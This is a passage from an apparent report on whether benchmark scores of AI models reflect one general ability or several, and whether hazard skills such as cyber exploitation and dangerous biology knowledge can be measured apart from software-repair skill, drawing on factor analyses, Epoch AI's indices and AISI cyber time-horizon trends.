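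The findings of Burnell and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because three related abilities and one dominant dimension are largely two choices of axes for the same scores. Burnell and colleagues used a method that spreads the variance over several factors and allows them to correlate. The factors correlated at between 0.22 and 0.51. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so a principal component analysis of the standardized scores would give a first component that accounts for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27 of the variance, or about 58%.

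Twenty-nine models is also a very small sample for so many tasks. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually hope for at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so small a sample, and a second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, grouped most of the tasks the same way.

The study's most relevant result concerns instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), a difference that a single general score would have hidden. The tuned models also differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only a hint that one kind of training can raise one ability and lower another.

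Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. According to Kearns, they used the task descriptions to assign the tasks to several human abilities, but the data supported only two factors. The first is a general factor on which every benchmark loads heavily, with an average loading of 0.81, which corresponds to 66% of the variance. The second combines reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Model size explained only about a quarter of the differences between models on the general factor, a weaker link than Kearns found.

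The most recent factor study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), uses newer and harder tests. It analyzes the scores of 156 models on ten current benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The study uses parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data of the same size would. This method kept one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance.

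The loadings range from 0.77 to 0.94:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Share of variance from the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench | Agent tasks on a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| τ-Bench | Agents in conversation with users | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 | 59% |

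The two agent benchmarks are closest to what a permission test would measure, and the general factor leaves nearly a third of the variation in each unexplained. Some of that variation is noise. Some may be skill at long tasks, but if the two benchmarks shared much of that skill, it should have appeared as a second factor, and it didn't. The general factor explains more of the variation in a question-and-answer test like GPQA Diamond than in the agent benchmarks, although another set of exam questions has the lowest loading of all.

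Haznitrama and colleagues regard the single factor as a defect of current benchmarks, many of which they think measure the same thing. They adapted three psychological tests to see whether other tests would behave differently. Across ten models, average performance on the three correlated at 0.86 with a general average of standard benchmarks. But one version of one test, in which models see a grid of shapes and pick the missing piece, correlated with that general average at only 0.09. With only ten models, the 95% interval for that figure is very wide, from roughly −0.57 to 0.68. Still, a new test won't necessarily follow the factor that dominates the usual benchmarks, and hazard tests are often new.

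### One scale for models and benchmarks

Methods based on correlations work best when all the models take all the tests, and over several years this becomes impossible. GPT-2 would score zero on today's hard mathematics problems, and today's models get nearly everything right on the tests that challenged GPT-2. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula:

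score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is a slope that depends on how varied the benchmark's tasks are. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

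A computer searches for the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link the tests they took. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the published index. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results to score a model.

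The index gives each model only one number, so a single dimension is built into its design. The evidence that one number is enough has to come from how well it predicts benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average, though it was fitted to those same scores.

A harder test used METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it on software tasks. Of the measures in these studies, it probably comes closest to showing how long an agent can work alone. The researchers fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models. On the rest, the line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. SWE-bench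 Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs, predicted the time horizon less accurately than guessing the average.

SWE-bench Verified is also one of the benchmarks that the index predicts badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper takes this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google for images, and notes that a separate analysis of almost the same data found a second component with this pattern. A company choosing a code-repair agent would therefore do better to look at repair tests than at the general index alone.

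### Models that are close together

Epoch AI also compares benchmarks directly, without fitting a model of ability. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its notes on the analysis, and the 0.79 and 0.68 figures are swapped in the notes. Epoch writes in the summary that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them, which makes sense only if 0.79 is the within-category figure.

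Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models. With five models, two rankings have to agree perfectly to pass the usual 5% test of significance. Many of the individual correlations are therefore very rough estimates.

Epoch also warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models span a wider range of release dates. METR's time horizons go back to a version of GPT-2 from 2019, while the benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024.

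People who apply a threshold are usually comparing similar models. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* appeared in late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on its scale. By the paper's conversion, 0.2 units is about a doubling of the time horizon, so the general index separated the ten, but not by much. When models are this similar, specific skill or luck accounts for more of the difference between their scores on any one test.

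The high figures in these studies mostly reflect the large differences between weak and strong models. An exploit test can still separate two agents with similar general scores, as it did with Opus 5 and Mythos 5. A company choosing among the ten best repair agents, and hoping to find one with weak exploit skills, faces roughly this kind of comparison.

### Very few hazard tests

None of this research set out to compare useful skills with dangerous ones, and the choice of tests reflects that.

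| Study | Models | Tests | Dedicated hazard tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0 | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 0 | First component, nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 0 | One factor, 75% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 | 38 | 1 | One capability score for each model |

The HELM tasks include one on recognising toxic comments and one on social bias, but these have little to do with the ability to cause serious harm. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, is the only benchmark in the table that bears on that ability. No study tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although several include ordinary science questions.

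Adding a hazard test would hardly have changed the reported shares of variance. Ruan and colleagues did not standardize their benchmark scores before the analysis, so a benchmark on which models differ by many percentage points counts for more than one on which they differ by a few. Suppose the eight benchmarks each had a standard deviation of 15 points, and someone added an exploit test on which most models score close to zero, giving it a standard deviation of 3 points. The exploit test would contribute 9 of the 1,809 units of total variance. Even if the three components explained none of the variance in exploit scores, they would still explain 96.5% of the total instead of 97%.

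A standard scale would give the exploit test equal weight, but it wouldn't distinguish between models that all score zero. That requires cyber tests that are harder to max out and models strong enough to make progress on them, and both now exist. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. The mathematics and software engineering indices reuse benchmarks from the general index, so some agreement with it is automatic. The cyber index draws on many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so it offers a fairer comparison. Epoch adjusts all three to the same overall level as the general index. A model with a cyber score above its general score is therefore better at cyber tasks than most models of similar general ability, but the gap doesn't measure how much damage the model could do.

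## Studies that find further dimensions after scale and date are removed

Large gaps between weak and strong models can hide smaller differences between skills. Some researchers therefore remove the effect of model size or release date before they count dimensions, and others fit several dimensions from the start. Both groups find more than one dimension, though some of the extra ones come from how they transformed the scores or which models they sampled.

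### Taking out model size

Kearns used a much larger sample than the earlier factor studies: 4,395 openly available models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. He analyzed their results on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on which no language model beat the average human when the collection was released. One task is to track who holds which object after a series of swaps, and another is to spot sarcasm.

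The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks about looking up the attributes of listed objects. The lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts each task's score from the logarithm of the parameter count, subtracted the prediction, and correlated the remainders between tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

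Controlling for parameter count removed a quarter of the average correlation. The remainder isn't all general ability, because parameter count is a rough measure of scale. Two models with 7 billion parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text. A measure that captured this difference would presumably have removed more.

The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. The leaderboard's models share only 64 architectures, and many are probably closely related. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, while Kearns dropped only models with missing results.

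### A statistical model with size built in

Kearns wanted to improve on the method of Ruan and colleagues, who computed principal components directly from benchmark scores and only afterwards related them to training compute. He objects that components obtained in this way absorb the effect of scale. His own "structured capabilities model" puts size into the calculation from the beginning and gives every task an error term:

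capability = weight × log(parameters) + a part that size doesn't explain

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + task error

The transformation straightens out the S-curve that scores follow. If c is the score a model would get by guessing, then, apart from a shift and a rescaling for each task,

transformed score = log((score − c) / (1 − score)).

On a task with four options, c, the score expected from guessing, is 25%. An improvement from 60% to 64% raises the transformed score by 0.21, while one from 26% to 30%, close to guessing level, raises it by 1.66, about eight times as much.

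Kearns's comparison of different versions shows which of these changes matters:

| Version | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72% | 16% | – |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the variance that the tasks have in common. With raw scores, one factor dominates, much as in the earlier studies. In the full version, it splits into two large factors and a smaller one. The transformation accounts for nearly all of this change, since the middle row, which leaves out size, has almost the same split. Kearns, however, concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, and that including size showed it was illusory. Including size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity on two standard criteria, but the version without size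 was slightly better on measures of fit alone.

The transformation is reasonable, but it also magnifies chance differences in scores. Most of the tasks have 250 questions, so a model with a true success rate of 26% will typically score nearly three points above or below that. A four-point gap between two such models could easily be chance, and the transformation turns it into a large gap. The error terms absorb some of this noise, but they assume that errors on a task are as large for strong models as for weak ones, which isn't true after the transformation.

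It is also doubtful that the three factors are different kinds of skill. They appear one after another as models grow. The first, which covers tasks like counting objects and working out dates, rises early. The second, which includes sarcasm and judgements about causes, rises later. The third, which covers puzzles with many steps, is mostly present in the largest models. Models' scores on tasks of similar difficulty begin to differ at about the same model size, and this alone might group those tasks into one factor, even if a single ability lay behind the tasks in all three. An exploit test that only the strongest models can do might come out as a separate factor for the same reason.

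All three factors still rise with model size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each. If size were their only connection, they would correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. So the factors are distinct, but a model's score on one gives a fair indication of its scores on the others.

Kearns ran a prediction experiment, which would normally help to decide whether extra dimensions are real. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of models to learn how scores on the missing task depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%'s scores on that task. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone.

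He reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between his method and principal components, so the difference could easily be due to chance. About 70% of the average gain comes from a single task, a puzzle about the timing of events. Pairing the two methods' errors task by task is a more sensitive comparison, but with his published figures it still gives a p-value of about 0.18.

More importantly for separation in information, both methods used five dimensions, so the experiment doesn't test whether five dimensions predict better than one general score. It does show that they predict far better than parameter count. None of the 19 tasks involves agents, hacking or weapons, and Kearns says the most urgent extension is to safety tests.

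### Taking out release date

Krakauer did the same exercise with release date, using far fewer models. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (competition mathematics). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. To remove its effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and kept only each model's distance above or below the line.

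Even so, the first component accounted for 77% of the variance that was left, and no second component explained more than would be expected from random data. The remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged 0.71, so a model that is better at programming than its release date would predict tends to be better at science too. This is good evidence against the possibility that skills correlate only because every generation improves at everything.

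The benchmarks could also measure partly separate things, since a correlation of 0.71 after removing release date means that one benchmark predicts about half of the variation in another (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The other half is a mixture of luck and skills specific to the test, and running five benchmarks once each can't show how much of it is skill.

### Did the general factor decline?

Krakauer's more striking claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models by period and analysed each group on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

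| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A second component explains about 35% of the variance and seems to separate this kind of long search from broad recall. If so, a new training method added a dimension along which models' skills differ.

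If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average by chance alone. The observed 64% is therefore hardly evidence of a general factor, weak or strong, and the second component's 35% is also about what chance would produce. Krakauer says that his permutation test, which compares the components with those of shuffled data, can't be run on so few models, and he calls the result descriptive.

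The fall between the two middle periods is better supported. With GPQA Diamond included and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence, as developers moved from building bigger models to specialised training and new architectures. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%, which left the later models less room to differ. If the spread in the models' general abilities shrank to a little over half its earlier size, that alone would produce the same drop, with no change in how the skills relate. Seven models per period are too few to choose between these explanations.

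HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, correlated at only 0.04 in a larger set of six benchmarks. Krakauer takes this to suggest that coding and difficult knowledge are nearly independent. But only nine models had results on all six tests, and a second component again failed the permutation test.

### An apparent trade-off between skills

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks' scores, and seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. If he is right, this would strongly support measuring the capabilities separately, because a developer could expect a model that improves at repair to get relatively worse at something else.

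But the negative correlations mostly result from removing the first component. That component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so each model's five remainders must sum to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark must be below expectation on others. With five tests and equally large remainders, the average correlation has to be about −0.25, which is close to the reported −0.24.

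The pattern around that average could be informative. The remaining correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, so hard reasoning and routine execution may form two weak groups. The groups aren't very stable. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 0.13 among models from the next six months.

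An analyst could easily make the same mistake with a repair agent. If the general score comes from a few tests that include repair and exploitation, subtracting it can make the two skills negatively correlated even if training on repair doesn't make a model worse at exploitation. To avoid this, the analyst would need a general score from tests that include neither skill.

### A dimension named after Claude

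A third approach removes the general score instead of size and date, then looks at which models do better or worse than that score predicts. Epoch AI did this with the raw scores behind its capabilities index, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance, well below the figures in most earlier studies. These benchmarks are more varied, and include games and computer-aided design as well as exams. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled them in with estimates from the five most similar models, so the exact share deserves little weight.

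The second component was only borderline when compared with random data. It gives high weights to agent tasks: office work in a simulated company, operating a desktop computer, and building factories in the game Factorio. It gives negative weights to understanding video, predicting the physics in a picture, and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

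This is weaker evidence about how skills are related than one would expect from the number of models. Models from the same developer share much of their training, so comparing the two ends of the scale is close to comparing two companies.

Epoch AI relates the result to the question of whether we live in a "deep" world, with one underlying ability, or a "contingent" one, where developers train many abilities at once. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

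Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Epoch AI regards the money that developers spend on specialised training tasks for particular industries as potentially stronger evidence. If general ability were enough, developers would seem to have little reason to pay for so much specialised material. But training on these tasks might improve performance well beyond them, in which case the spending would be compatible with a deep world.

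The post proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. They should in a deep world, but there would be no reason to expect that in a contingent one. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual, because they can't see what the models trained on. There is also a selection effect, because a benchmark attracts more attention when the best models do badly on it than when they do as expected.

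Exploitation partly serves as this test. Mythos Preview acquired the skill without explicit training, which favours the deep reading, at least for closely related skills. But exploitation isn't very unusual for a model trained on huge amounts of code. Hands-on laboratory skill would be a better candidate, if anyone could write a fair test of it.

If the contingent reading is closer to the truth, commercial demand should affect which dangerous capabilities can be measured separately. Epoch AI expects that in that case developers would still improve models across the board, but would have to pay for each gain. Security companies pay for models that understand exploits, so exploit scores would keep up with the general score. Fewer legitimate customers want help growing a dangerous virus, so that skill could lag, except where it overlaps with what drug researchers want.

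### Four axes instead of one

The most direct way to look for further dimensions is to fit several at once and test whether they predict scores better than one does. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had earlier added human results to the scale that underlies Epoch's index, and hoped to add more axes. More axes were needed because no single order of difficulty can fit both people and AI models. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

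A four-axis version of the index followed in September 2026. Each test-taker, human or AI, has four abilities, and each benchmark has a loading on every one of them:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(weighted sum of four abilities − difficulty))

Here c is again the score from guessing. The formula resembles the one behind the original index, except that a weighted sum has taken the place of a single capability. Its builders named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on one ability and almost nothing else:

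| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract and visual puzzles) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair), Remote Labor Index (paid freelance work), GBAEval |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar older tests |

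This is the first of these analyses in which hazard tests help define a dimension. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. It belongs to the science axis, whereas SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, which resemble permission tests, belong to the agentic one. For the repair agent, that would mean a biology test provides information that its software scores don't.

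The builders compared versions of the formula by their predictive density, which measures how well each version predicts scores left out of the fitting. The procedure leaves out one score at a time, calculates how probable the fitted formula makes the true value, and adds up the logarithms. The version with four axes beat the one-axis version by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, and the three-axis version by 191 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding the second and third axes.

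A margin of 30 standard errors is not due to chance, but not all of it reflects differences between AI models. The table includes around fifty human results, and the puzzles that people do so well on are among the hardest for a single axis to fit. The axis for older tests partly reflects release dates, because nobody has run the tests that best define it on a model released after mid-2024. Some benchmarks also share questions. For example, the table lists GPQA Diamond alongside its own biology and chemistry parts, so a held-out score on one may be easy to predict from the others.

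### How much the axes depend on assumptions

Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and four abilities must be estimated for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. When the builders fitted the four axes without further assumptions, repeated runs ended with two different sets of axes. They resolved this by adding two assumptions. The first is that human experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, with similar orderings for other groups. The second favors estimates that place each new release in a model family above the one before, by a larger margin if more time has passed.

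With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, but four still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, mostly on the agentic axis. The assumptions improved predictions by 107 points, so they aren't arbitrary.

The assumption about families, however, makes the index poorly suited to detecting a successful attempt to separate the skills. If a developer removed dangerous biology skills from its next model while making it better at software, the calculation would tend to place that model higher on the science axis than its predecessor unless someone ran a biology test on it. A biology score could correct this, but with six scores per model there may not be one.

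The formula also lets strength on one axis make up for weakness on another. This suits many benchmarks, but serious harm may require several abilities at once. For example, a model with outstanding knowledge of biology wouldn't be much help in developing a new pathogen if it couldn't carry a long project through. In a version where a benchmark requires all of its abilities together, the calculation didn't converge. An intermediate version converged under heavy constraints but made worse predictions.

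### What the science axis means for biology tests

Even a real difference between the science and agentic axes wouldn't make restrictions easy to avoid. On WMDP chemistry, experts with a doctorate in the field score 43% and the best model scores 81%. On WMDP biology, the scores are 61% and 88%. Leading models have probably passed every human group on the science axis, but on the agentic axis they were only reaching the level of skilled generalists in the summer of 2026. A hazard threshold set at expert level on questions like these would restrict nearly every modern model, whether or not it could repair software.

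The builders caution that the science axis measures broad recall across a field more than the ability to do research. It is therefore a poor basis for a threshold by itself. A low score would be reassuring, because a model can't pass on facts it doesn't know, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model could guide someone through the practical work.

The two axes also differ in test format, which complicates calling them separate kinds of knowledge. Nearly everything that defines the science axis is a short-answer question, while the agentic axis consists of long tasks. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, the difference between the axes could come from the test method as much as from the subject. A day-long biology project, such as designing proteins, might then fall on the agentic axis with software repair, and a written exam on exploits might fall on the science axis.

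### What remains unknown about cyber tests

The clearest part of this evidence does not cover cyber skills, because neither the benchmarks in the table of axes nor the human results that anchor the scale test hacking. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June, covering subjects that include cybersecurity, and another thirteen soon after.

Older data may not reveal a hazard dimension, however many tests it includes. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses AI evaluation, points out that factor analysis can't find a capability that nearly every model in a sample has, or that nearly every model lacks. Until recently, almost no model could produce complete exploits. The absence of a hazard dimension in the earlier studies is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

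Analysts could use existing tools to look for a dimension that separates dangerous skills from useful ones. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve of the expected score at each level of the general index. Analysts could check whether the same models score above these curves on several exploit tests with different formats, but not on repair tests in those formats. In the four-axis index, tests of dangerous biology knowledge group with other science questions and apart from software work. This is some evidence that dangerous biology can be measured separately from software skill, but it doesn't show that it can be measured separately from ordinary biology, which a company would need to do before trusting an agent with medical research.

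## Cyber and biology tests compared with coding and agentic tests

Some studies partly fill this gap by comparing cyber or biology results with results on coding, agent tasks or general ability. Cyber scores have risen roughly in step with the others, although in spring 2026 they passed a level that a forecast based on general ratings had predicted for the end of the year. Biology exam scores follow general ability at least as closely, but a laboratory trial of 153 novices found no clear increase in what they could do with AI help.

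### Forecasting hacking from a general rating

If one general ability drove both coding and hacking, someone who knew how fast it was rising could forecast both. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts of this kind for the best models of January 2026 on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs, is close to a permission test. Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, is a hazard test. RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from machine-learning research, could serve as either.

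Their general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The Elo formula, which chess federations use to rank players, turns the votes into a rating for each model. The forecast then takes two steps:

rating of the best model = a × date + b

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^−(g × rating + h))

The first line is the same for every benchmark, while g and h differ between benchmarks. So if models improve faster than the line predicts, all the forecasts should be too low.

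Pimpale and colleagues had first compared six methods on 38 older models and six benchmarks, mostly of the question-and-answer kind. They fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the best of the later ones. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
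| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The principal component did slightly better than Elo, but it requires every model to have taken the same benchmarks, whereas nearly all leading models have an Elo rating. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and none of the six benchmarks involved agents or hacking, so the table gives little idea of the error to expect when forecasting Cybench scores a year ahead.

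The researchers ran 17 models with the same simple tools, mainly a command line and a file editor, to fit the curves for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They made a second set of forecasts that also used the best published results, from teams who had built more elaborate software around the models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up.

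| | Simple tools, January 2026 | Best set-up, January 2026 | Date of reaching 90%, best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 |

For RE-Bench they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

With simple tools, the coding and hacking forecasts are practically the same. The gap between 87% and 66% comes from the other software, and Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because far fewer people had tried to get good results out of models on Cybench. It would therefore be misleading to read the gap as a difference in the models' abilities.

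### A forecast that missed in two directions

The coding forecast was a little too high. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) gives SWE-bench scores of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If no other model did better, the best score was about six points below the January forecast, well within the method's usual error. Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in April, so models passed 90% about a month later than expected.

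On Cybench, the forecast was much too cautious. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges, and it solved every one every time. Models had therefore passed 90% by April 2026 at the latest, eight months before the best guess and at the very beginning of the forecast's 95% range. (Anthropic left out five of the 40 challenges because of limits in its infrastructure, but failing all five would still have left the score at 87.5%.)

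A faster rise in general ability can't explain both errors, since it would have brought both dates forward. Hacking skill may have pulled ahead of general ability. Or developers may have begun to put as much effort into cyber tests as into coding tests, closing a gap that came from effort rather than skill. The coding benchmark may also have a ceiling. The forecasting curve assumes that models can reach 100%, but Epoch AI points out that faulty problem statements can make a benchmark's highest scores impossible to reach. Effort probably explains much of the Cybench error, given how similar the two forecasts with simple tools were.

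The reason would have made little difference to a company that relied on the forecast. If its hazard threshold had been 90% on Cybench, it would have planned for repair agents to stay below the threshold until December, but would have had to restrict the best one in April.

### Two horizons that double every few months

Time horizons allow a comparison over a longer period. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures them on tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate times for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

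In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI calculates that the horizon on METR's software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored far above the cyber trend. The exact gap is hard to tell because the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours. Six tasks take more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Both models worked under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI imposes partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

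Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software series shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. A model can land far above a trend line and still barely change its slope, because the slope also depends on all the other models. The small change therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking but an ordinary step in software. When AISI left out any one of the models before Mythos Preview, the cyber doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

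The similarity of the two doubling times is also weak evidence of a link between the skills, because skills that both improve steadily will correlate across model generations anyway. Suppose developers release models evenly over 18 months, while the software horizon doubles every 4.2 months and the cyber horizon every 4.7. Suppose also that a typical model is half a doubling above or below each trend, and that its deviation from one trend is unrelated to its deviation from the other. The logarithms of the two horizons would still correlate at about 0.84 across the models.

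Series like these can also miss the kind of model a company wants for software repair, one that is excellent at that work but poor at hacking. AISI fits its cyber trend to the most capable models at each date, so such a model would never affect the doubling time.

### Models of about the same age

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, so comparing them removes most of the effect of release date. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval of one to five months).

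Mythos Preview was ahead on general ability as well. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the general index, argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's recent rate of improvement was 1.86 to 4.3 times its earlier rate, depending on where the earlier period ends. The error bars are wide because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a strong model. The general and cyber figures use different baselines, so they can't be subtracted directly. Still, much of the lead in cyber skill is about what one would expect from a model that had improved this much at everything.

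Individual benchmarks show the same thing, up to a point. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure, and they make it easier to compare gains that start from different levels:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 times |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67% | 83% | 2.4 times |
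| USAMO 2026 (a mathematics olympiad) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 times |

Bennett reports the first and last of these results, and Anthropic reports the CyberGym scores. Mythos Preview's odds of success improved more on repair than on CyberGym, and most on mathematics, so this table alone doesn't suggest a particular strength in cyber. But CyberGym only tests whether a model can trigger a flaw that someone has already described, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models are close to the highest achievable score. Mythos Preview stands out more in exploiting flaws. It far outdid Opus 4.6 on the Firefox test, and Cheng and colleagues call its ability to develop exploits a "step-change".

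So a correlation between coding and cyber scores would depend heavily on which cyber test is used. Scores on tests of recognising or triggering flaws are likely to follow coding scores closely, but scores on exploitation tests could follow them only loosely for years, while nearly every model scores zero, and then catch up within months.

Models weaker than Mythos Preview were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, one of the most thoroughly audited programs, had already scanned it with several AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

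Exploitation is also useful for repair, which complicates any plan to have agents find and fix bugs but leave exploitation alone. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, and attributes this partly to its skill with exploits, because building a working attack confirms that a flaw is real. Fewer false alarms would matter a great deal to an engineer who has to read every report from an overnight repair agent. A good permission test for repair would probably reward this too, so it would overlap more with the hazard test in what it measures.

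Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, but the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Some people who thought the model was overrated had been looking at results for the early version. Similarly, a company that tests an agent only once, before the developer has finished training it, could wrongly conclude that the finished agent is below the company's hazard threshold.

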